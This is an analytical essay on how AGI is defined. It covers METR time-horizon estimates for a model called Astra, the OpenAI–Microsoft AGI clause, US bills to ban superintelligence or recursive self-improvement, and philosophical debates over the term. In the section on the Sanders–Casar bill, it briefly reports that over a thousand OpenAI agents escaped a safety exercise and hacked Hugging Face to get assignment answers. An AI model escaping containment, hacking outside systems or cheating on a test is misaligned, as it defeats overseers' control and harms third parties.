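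Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody has shown Astra to be AGI, since without a stable definition nobody can show that it isn't AGI either.

### How long can Astra work reliably?

The charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so it matters how much work Astra can do without help. The usual measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures task difficulty by the time a human expert would need, not the time the AI spends working.

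Huxiu's figures for Astra, 12 hours at 50 per cent success and 70 minutes at 80 per cent, make sense only as the time an expert would need for the tasks. Astra should succeed at half of the tasks that take an expert 12 hours, though it might finish them in a fraction of that time.

METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success at a task that takes a person t hours is:

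P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If both of Huxiu's figures lie on one such curve, h is 12 and β is about 0.595. The curve then gives:

| Time a human expert needs | Astra's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 90% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The last row is an extrapolation, and METR's older set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but gives no success rate. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

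The update also included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Everyday work seems to be harder for AI than METR's main tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam (2026) compared horizons based on METR's measurements with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

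Part of the gap probably comes from context. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a new contractor could start on them straight away, while real jobs depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. The chance of a failure also rises with the number of tasks. If a job has ten tasks, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all ten will go right only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰), unless somebody catches the errors.

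### Verdicts on Astra

The same model gets quite different results under the four tests and three of the broader definitions.

| Test or definition | Verdict on Astra | Main evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous discovery | Probably passes, in mathematics | New results on prime numbers | A full record of human help, and discoveries in other fields |
| Research acceleration | Almost certainly fails | No sign of a fourfold rise across science | A measurement of Astra's own effect |
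| Self-improvement | Passes only if helping people improve AI is enough | Users report that it helps choose and train models | A trial without human supervision |
| Memory | Passes the weak version | Searchable notes and records | Evidence of improvement over weeks |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably fails | Uneven results on professional and computer tasks | A comparison with workers across most jobs |
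| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Probably fails | Notes earn little credit for memory storage | A published score |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Unknown | None that covers all ten | Ten scores, with a human comparison |

The verdict on discovery rests on two results that OpenAI published with the model. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that bound to 240, and Astra helped to reduce it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. One term in that bound had not changed for more than 80 years. OpenAI published the proofs with only an abridged record of Astra's reasoning. Readers therefore can't rule out that people gave Astra hints, so the verdict is only "probably".

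Some of the evidence on self-improvement concerns the abilities of earlier models, not Astra's. Franzen reports that an OpenAI researcher told reporters earlier models had played a major role in supervising Astra's training. Latent.Space (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra itself can help choose and train models, label data and direct other agents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reportedly considers it the "Automated AI Research Intern" he wanted. Because an intern works under supervision, this description is still well short of a closed loop of self-improvement.

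For memory, OpenAI says Astra can keep notes in Codex when its context window fills up and search earlier windows for details the notes left out. This should prevent some of the loss of detail that summaries cause. But the note-keeping and search are features of the harness, and they don't show that Astra gets better at a job with practice.

Brockman based his claim on computer use, yet there is surprisingly little evidence of how well Astra performs at work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable tasks. A good GDPval score wouldn't have proved the claim, but it would have been more relevant than a score on a puzzle game.

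OpenAI's unreleased models need to be judged separately. The internal model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof has a stronger claim than Astra to passing the discovery test, at least in mathematics, but outsiders can't test it on office work or memory. Nobody has shown that a single system can both produce such a proof and match Astra's computer skills.

### Have newer models changed the verdicts?

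The models released since September haven't clearly changed any of these verdicts. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on METR's evaluation-design task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. This is progress on judgement, but METR still found none of the designs useful.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (the successor to Astra), had the highest scores of any model on Epoch's capabilities index.

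## What has depended on how AGI is defined?

Under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, some of Microsoft's rights lasted only until AGI arrived. If OpenAI had declared in early 2026 that one of its models was AGI, Microsoft could have lost money. The companies removed that condition before Astra came out, so in September Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

### The AGI clause

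When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. The deal excluded AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this exclusion from the announcement to its end. It also quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine that illustrates the exclusion's purpose. OpenAI builds a superintelligence, sends its investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to helping humanity.

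It was hard to decide when AGI had arrived because the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" is too vague for a contract. According to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025), OpenAI's board alone could declare it. After a declaration, Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI itself, so Microsoft had little protection against an early declaration.

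In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Accounts differ on whether this threshold had to be met. It did in the report that Willison cites, while Ticong describes it as an alternative to a declaration of AGI.

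The $100 billion threshold makes more sense as a repayment condition. Once the early investors had received everything they were due, they would lose less if OpenAI kept its later technology to itself. The threshold makes little sense as a description of intelligence, because a narrow system that was very good at choosing advertisements might earn that much, while a general system would never earn it if its owner gave it away.

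The companies rewrote the clause in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. After verification, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would also have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. AGI would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the rule that developers could reach OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. But Microsoft would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even for models built after AGI. It could also now pursue AGI by itself.

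The panel mattered because OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early. If its payments to Microsoft came to $5 billion a year, for example, and the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2026, OpenAI would have saved $20 billion by the end of 2030. The announcement did not name the panel's members or the definition they would apply, and for a model like Astra the result could easily have depended on the definition.

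On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April they replaced the clause with fixed dates. OpenAI (2026) said its payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

| Period | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft stood to lose | What it would have kept |
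|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Later models | Existing models |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, then the expert panel | Exclusivity, shared revenue and research methods | Models and products through 2032 |
| Since 27 April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | A non-exclusive licence through 2032 |

OpenAI said one reason for the change was greater predictability. This is plausible, because payments that stop in 2030 are easier to value than payments that stop when a panel recognises AGI. Valuing those requires predicting both how the technology will develop and what the panel will decide.

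Ordinary bargaining probably mattered at least as much. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and the new terms let it offer all its products there. Microsoft gave up its exclusivity but got payments that a declaration of AGI could not stop. The amendment was at least the third revision of the contract since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

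Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived, and that this can move valuations and trigger regulation. The clause was probably the clearest example of that power. OpenAI and Microsoft first shared the power with a panel, then dropped the clause without ever publishing an agreed definition.

### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter also commits it to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI worries that a race in the last stages of development would leave no time for safety precautions. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

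Nobody can estimate that chance without knowing what would count as success. Suppose a safety-conscious rival is likely to automate AI research by the end of 2027, but its models are still poor at most office jobs. OpenAI should already be helping the rival under the self-improvement test, but could reasonably keep competing under the charter's own work-based definition.

The promise also depends on the words "before we do." If Brockman is right that OpenAI's own model has brought the world into the AGI era, no rival can now get there first. A company can therefore escape the promise by adopting an easy definition of AGI and saying it has met it. OpenAI would also judge which rivals are safety-conscious, and it has an obvious interest in finding that none are.

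### A legal definition of superintelligence

A vague criminal law can do more harm than a vague company promise because it can send people to prison. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

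The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, and changed its definition of superintelligence before introducing it on 23 September. The earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill as introduced covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however narrow its other abilities are.

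The earlier wording, "match or exceed", would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence, because a machine that only matches people across a broad range of tasks is AGI in the usual sense. The later wording, "beats", still sets a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system that beats people in most domains is close to what OpenAI's charter calls AGI. Like many definitions of AGI, the bill's definition also leaves open which people to compare the system with.

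The September summary included any system that people could "easily" modify to reach the threshold. Many definitions of AGI leave open whether such systems count. If adding a file of notes would bring Quill, the imaginary system without long-term memory, up to the threshold, Quill would count even without the notes.

Another bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, combines the same criteria differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025, and it would set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill describes superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. If a system must meet all three criteria, this category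 is much narrower than one that only requires beating people at most tasks.

A Senate defence bill from July 2025 defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The word "potential" makes this definition very loose, but the bill would only create a committee to study AGI and report to Congress. Little harm would follow if the committee studied a system that turned out not to be AGI.

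Ordinary usage won't settle what the words mean in law, because people can use "superintelligence" for any AI, including every chatbot. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump said the same week that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

### Banning the steps towards it

The Sanders–Casar bill doesn't wait for superintelligence. It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and one is enough. They include the ability to:

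- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

There is good reason to include such traits, because AI agents don't need to be superintelligent to cause harm. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders' announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment.

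But the list is broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has some of the banned traits, citing the sponsors' own press release, which said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine, is hostile to the bill, but its reading of the text seems fair. People may disagree about whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research, but the bill doesn't apply that qualifier to automation or specify how much of the research a system must be able to automate.

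This may be what the sponsors want, since their bill would pause the most advanced AI anyway. But it fits less well with Casar's excitement about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs, which Roll Call reported. A general system good enough to transform medical research would probably speed up AI research too, and the bill would then ban it. A specialised medical tool would be more likely to stay legal.

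The phrase "could lead to" might cover more than the list does. If a court accepted Patel's argument that an AI able to learn on the job might quickly become a superintelligence, an office assistant with real continual learning could have a precursor characteristic.

### How would a ban on self-improvement be worded?

Casar has since called for a narrower law. On 6 November 2026, a day after METR's report on Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on that subject alone should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the earlier bill. But Reason found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

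The skinny bill's authors could choose among at least three kinds of wording:

| What the law would forbid | What it would cover now | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI that designs and develops its successor with no human involvement | No known system | A company could keep one person in the loop to approve each step |
| AI that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | Probably the leading models | It might also cover ordinary coding assistants |
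| AI research that goes more than twice as fast because of AI | Possibly Anthropic's | Somebody has to measure the speed-up |

The last wording would resemble the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. A prosecutor would struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company had crossed that threshold, even though this wording sounds the most exact. The error range of METR's estimate for Anthropic extended well above and below a doubling, and METR could only guess how much of the increase came from AI.

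A bipartisan bill would collect better evidence first. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which he introduced with the Republican Pat Harrigan. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to track how well AI systems research and develop later models by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask companies to estimate how much of that work AI had done without human review, and to explain how they made the estimate. This monitoring doesn't require a definition of how much self-improvement is too much, though a later ban would.

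### Laws that count operations and dollars

Some AI laws don't define intelligence or require anyone to decide whether a model is AGI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold.

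The Sanders–Casar bill also sets a threshold based on computing power, though only for its temporary pause. Stan reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of California's figure. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place.

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. For a standard language model, it is roughly:

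C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill would pause this model, but SB 53 wouldn't cover it. A company could work this out in a minute, but it might have to build the model and test it for months to learn whether the model beats people in most domains.

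But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given level of ability every year, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with 6.25 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below both thresholds. This would happen sooner if AI speeds up AI research, so lawmakers would have to keep revising the thresholds.

Revenue is an even weaker guide to ability. A small company could train a dangerous model before selling anything, and a large one could make most of its money from something harmless. But revenue shows which companies can afford to write safety reports. These thresholds work reasonably well for laws that require paperwork from big developers. They would be a poor basis for a permanent ban on superintelligence because they don't measure whether a system is superintelligent.

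### How wording moves forecasts

Forecasts depend on definitions in a different way, since a small change in the question can move the answer by decades even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Imagine a forecaster who divides human work into 1,000 tasks. She expects the dates when machines master them to follow a bell curve centred on 2030, with about two thirds falling between 2025 and 2035. Her forecast for AGI then depends on how many tasks it has to master:

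| AGI must master | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks | 2030 |
| 90 per cent | About 2036 |
| 99 per cent | About 2042 |
| All 1,000 | About 2046 |

Forecasts can depend on phrasing even when two questions seem to describe the same achievement. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the survey mentioned earlier, with 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task (median 2047), and others estimated when every occupation could be fully automated (median 2116). Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

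The order of the questions may partly explain the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered several particular ones, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This probably made them think harder about the difficult cases. Either way, the gap suggests that many of the researchers didn't have a settled forecast.

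The medians also don't show how much uncertainty there was. Aguilera Briones reports that the same survey gave a 10 per cent chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply by 2027. People could therefore cite the survey to call AGI either distant, by quoting 2047, or urgent, by quoting 2027.

More recent forecasts often define the milestone more precisely. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but are much less sure that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks by then. The same people made both forecasts from the same evidence, so the difference comes from the milestones. The terms of the bet between Marcus and Brundage are also fairly precise, although a judge would still have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-standard book.

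The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is for automated AI research, while Hassabis's date of 2030 is for AGI, by which he means a system with every human cognitive ability. Patel's date of 2032 is for AI that learns on the job. Because these are different milestones, the forecasters may disagree by much less than five years. If a company automates AI research in 2027 and builds a system with every human cognitive ability in 2030, the AI Futures Project and Hassabis will both have been right.

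## What makes one definition better than another?

How good a definition of AGI is depends partly on what it is used for. Two forecasters can use different definitions without much harm, as long as each says what she means, but a court or a regulator needs a single definition.

Aguilera Briones lists four possible uses:

- adjudication, or deciding whether a particular system is AGI when a law or contract depends on the answer;
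- coordination, or giving people a shared vocabulary;
- forecasting, or making predictions that people can later check;
- risk-gating, or triggering precautions in time.

A shared vocabulary can be vague, but a contract can't. Precautions and contracts also need different amounts of evidence. Suppose a false alarm costs C, a missed warning costs L, and the chance that a system has crossed the line is p. Acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

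p > C / (C + L)

If a missed warning would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, a 1 per cent chance of AGI is enough to justify acting. In a contract where wrongly declaring AGI costs about as much as wrongly denying it, the evidence has to make AGI more likely than not. The same test results could therefore justify new safeguards but not a payment under the contract.

### Why the disagreement lasts

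In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy and art. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about how to apply them, even when they have more facts. For example, two people might agree that a country holds fair elections and that three families own all its newspapers, but disagree about whether it is a democracy. Both understand the word, but one gives more weight to the elections and the other to who owns the press. They care about the answer because calling a country a democracy praises it.

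Gallie thought people use such concepts to praise an achievement that has several parts, and that their view of it may change with circumstances. They know that others dispute their usage, and they all look back to the same example.

AGI fits most of this description. "Intelligent" is a compliment, intelligence has many parts, and everyone in the dispute knows that others define the term differently. It is less clear that they share an example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Gopnik denies that people have general intelligence. Aguilera Briones leaves this point open and relies only on Gallie's prediction that more evidence about what AI can do won't end the dispute.

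Some arguments about AGI end once two people explain that they have different tests in mind. But people who agree that a system does most office work superbly and never learns from its mistakes may still disagree about whether it should be called AGI, and another benchmark won't settle that disagreement.

Lasting disagreement about a definition can be useful. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite privacy, where some scholars think that continuing dispute lets the concept adapt to new technology. A definition of privacy agreed on in 1900 would probably not have covered location data.

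### Replacing a vague word with a precise one

In 1950, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a more practical method, explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more precise one that suits a purpose. One of his examples was "fish", a word people once used for almost anything that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced that broad concept with a narrower one that excluded whales, because the remaining animals had much more in common.

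Carnap wanted a replacement concept to be similar to the old one, exact, simple and fruitful, meaning that it should help people discover general truths. These aims often conflict. California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is exact and simple, but it has little to do with what people mean by general intelligence. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to ordinary usage but much less exact. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten scores are less simple than either, but they have been fruitful in at least one way, since they drew attention to the tested models' lack of long-term memory storage.

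A vague word can have more than one replacement. Physicists replaced "warm" with temperature, but weather forecasters also publish a "feels like" temperature that accounts for wind and humidity, which is more useful for choosing a coat. AGI could likewise have one replacement for contracts and another for safety rules. This partly answers Gallie, because people who will never agree on what intelligence is may still agree on what should trigger a safety audit.

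### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones uses Carnap's approach to judge definitions of AGI by how well they would settle a public dispute. He rates each one low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Testability: competent people could agree on whether a system had passed.
2. Generality: a system needs breadth across fields chosen in advance, or success at tasks it wasn't prepared for.
3. Autonomy: the wording makes clear whether the system has to act by itself. Either answer is acceptable.
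4. Comparison: the wording makes clear who or what the system has to match.
5. Stability: the rule keeps its meaning over time, and changes apply only to future results.

| Type of definition | Example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | His own composite | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
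| Levels of ability | Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental tests | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency | Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

He also includes the view that no single shared definition of AGI is available or even desirable, because definitions of intelligence reflect disputed values. This view sets no threshold, so it scores low on testability and gets no other scores. None of the definitions rates high on stability. ARC Prize, for example, gave public reasons for moving from its first benchmark to its second, but scores on the two are not directly comparable.

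A separate audit of who controls the definition records who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who decides whether a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can change the rule. Aguilera Briones doesn't turn these facts into a score, because a definition can be sound even if its author benefits from it. But the facts matter when a company's threshold affects the public. OpenAI's leaders make the final decisions under its Preparedness Framework, on the advice of an internal safety group. Anthropic also judges itself, but it publishes risk reports and a log of changes, and says it wants outside review.

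He is especially concerned about countries that have to regulate AI with definitions written elsewhere. The 19 countries in a Latin American index produce about 6.6 per cent of the world's output but receive 1.12 per cent of global AI investment. He thinks such countries should be able to examine a definition, dispute it and refuse later changes to it, though they don't need to write every definition themselves.

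### A claim that AGI has arrived

Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds only under the task-performance definition, and only if people accept that the chosen tasks are broad enough. Under the economic definition, it can't be settled without evidence that AI can replace workers across the economy. The systems rank as "Emerging" on Morris and colleagues' levels, and the claim fails under the remaining two definitions.

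He explains that the claim is persuasive because it rests only on the tasks at which AI does better than "a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same standard, but they require a system to match that adult across all ten of their components.

The explanation is useful, but the result is less impressive than it sounds because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, did all the scoring and wrote the claim himself. He admits that nobody knows whether other people would give the same scores. The task-performance definition was also his own composite, with wording close to the claim's, so their agreement is unsurprising.

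His evidence comes from 2024 and 2025. The verdict under Chollet's definition relied on the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, and AI has done far better on that benchmark since. Repeating the exercise now might give a different answer under the same definition.

### Is AGI always relative to a set of tasks?

Aguilera Briones requires a definition to fix its tasks in advance. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that without a specified mix of tasks, "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning. He writes AGI as a relation:

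AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system, T is the set of possible tasks, and μ describes how often each task comes up. Π is the way of scoring performance, and B is the budget of time, memory, computing, data and tools. To qualify, the system has to meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, coping with small changes, and accurately judging its own chances of success.

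His main result is that changing only the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as AGI. To prove it, he takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, imagines a separate test for each, and sets the pass marks between the two scores.

The conclusion is correct but modest. A translator who knows French and no Korean will pass or fail in the same way. A one-task test is also a strange test of generality, and the proof doesn't cover all nine conditions. One condition is that practice on earlier tasks improves performance on new ones, which no choice of pass mark can guarantee.

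Majumdar also says that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being AGI. His proof doesn't establish this for every system, because a tiny change matters only when a system is already close to the failure limit. Suppose an AGI may fail at no more than 5 per cent of tasks. If a system currently fails at none, impossible tasks have to make up more than 5 per cent of the new mix before it stops being AGI. If it already fails at 4.5 per cent, adding about half a per cent of impossible tasks is enough.

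A third result is that, under his assumptions, no program can correctly decide from a system's description whether it is AGI for every possible system. He relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs. But testers usually want good evidence about one system, not a perfect method for all systems. And if there were a finite list of tasks with a fixed time limit for each, they could in principle run the system on every task.

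Majumdar concludes that schemes for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they require an AI to certify that it or its successor is AGI. Real schemes may not need this certification. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, only had to compare benchmark scores.

None of this shows that AGI is impossible or is a good reason to stop talking about it. "Tall" is relative too, since a tall jockey would be a short basketball player, but people use the word without trouble once they know the comparison. Majumdar's results are a good reason to ask which tasks someone has in mind when they talk about AGI.

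### The case for dropping the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their main goal. They think it worsens six problems:

- People who use the same word assume that they share a goal.
- Vague goals encourage claims that no experiment could refute.
- Researchers present choices about what to value as purely technical.
- Money, fashion and luck determine which goals win.
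- Developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for.
- The people AI affects, and experts in other subjects, have little say.

The point about putting off decisions is especially good. An engineer can test a lift because she knows how many people it has to carry, but nobody can test a product under normal operating conditions if its maker says it is for everything.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. But people disagree at least as much about what benefits human beings as they do about AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would leave that question to democratic debate. That may be the right way to settle it, but it doesn't make the goal more specific.

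In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, object to the "general" in AGI. They argue that people are specialists in the tasks that mattered for their survival. They say Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer can beat him. Hassabis replied to LeCun that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data.

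They think a useful definition has to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that every existing definition fails at least one of these criteria. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, meaning AI that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

Measuring the speed of learning is a good idea, similar to Chollet's. But Goldfeder and colleagues' criticisms also apply to their own definition. They object that testers could never finish checking the charter's growing list of tasks, yet their own "anything people can do" is a longer list. They also leave "useful" undefined. And they are too strict in requiring anything called general to be completely general, since people use the word for things with limits, such as a general store.

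### Altman's dismissals

Altman has argued less formally for dropping the term. He told the Snowflake audience that the definition mostly doesn't matter, and in the January 2025 Bloomberg interview, quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he called AGI "a very sloppy term". On the Big Technology Podcast, he proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", adding, "okay, fine, we built AGIs", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*.

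He wanted to move on to superintelligence, and suggested that a system would qualify if it could be a better US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person, even one helped by AI. This definition makes the comparison clear, but it would be hard to test because no country is likely to make an AI system its president.

Altman hasn't consistently said that AGI has already arrived. In July 2026 he told the podcast Invest Like the Best that AGI was very close but that models still couldn't learn continually or do complex physical tasks by themselves, as 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman looks back on OpenAI's hardest year"). On another podcast that month, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). The singularity usually means a point at which AI drives progress too fast for people to predict, and most people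 would expect it to come after AGI.

Information Age has also quoted him calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, because Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" while calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". If a company treats the term as marketing, outsiders have a reason to distrust its announcements, but the question behind the term may still be important.

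### The case for keeping it

That question is whether one system can do most of what human minds can do, and the answer matters in practice. When power looms replaced hand weavers, the weavers could look for work that looms couldn't do. A general machine might be able to do that other work too. A government that planned for AI by studying one occupation at a time could miss this.

Dropping the term "AGI" wouldn't remove the confusion, because replacements such as "superintelligence", "powerful AI" and "the singularity" are about as vague, and companies can use them just as freely in advertisements. AGI at least has a long record of definitions and criticism to compare new claims with.

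Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal but define it better, and accept that some definitions avoid some of the six problems they identify. But they think a single unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones, and that the term is now too hyped for careful definitions to help. This is a stronger argument against AGI as a goal than against AGI as a description, because researchers can describe a system as AGI without making AGI their only goal.

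The sensible compromise is to keep "AGI" as the name of a subject, as in headlines, and to use a more exact definition whenever money, law or safety depends on whether a system qualifies. A contract, for example, should specify the tasks, the pass mark and who judges the results.

### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

People often raise the standard for AI once a system meets it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up this habit, known as the AI effect, as "AI is anything that has not been done yet", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*. Altman told 龙's podcast that people in 2019 would certainly have called the models of 2026 AGI. In *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (2026), OpenAI's chief futurist tells Theo Jaffee that society may already have crossed the threshold without fully recognising it, because people get used to each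 new ability.

But people in 2019 could have been wrong about what their tests would show. Many people once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, yet it could do nothing except play chess, so dropping chess as a test of general intelligence was a correction.

Suppose a robot makes coffee in 50 strangers' kitchens, and a critic who had always accepted the coffee test says that it must also bake a cake. He might be right, but he should explain why. If he can show that the robot can only make coffee, he has found a fault in the test, but if he objects only because the robot passed, he is avoiding the result. He should also admit that it passed the old test, and apply the new one to every other robot. If he claims to be testing for ordinary human ability, most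 people should be able to pass the new test too.

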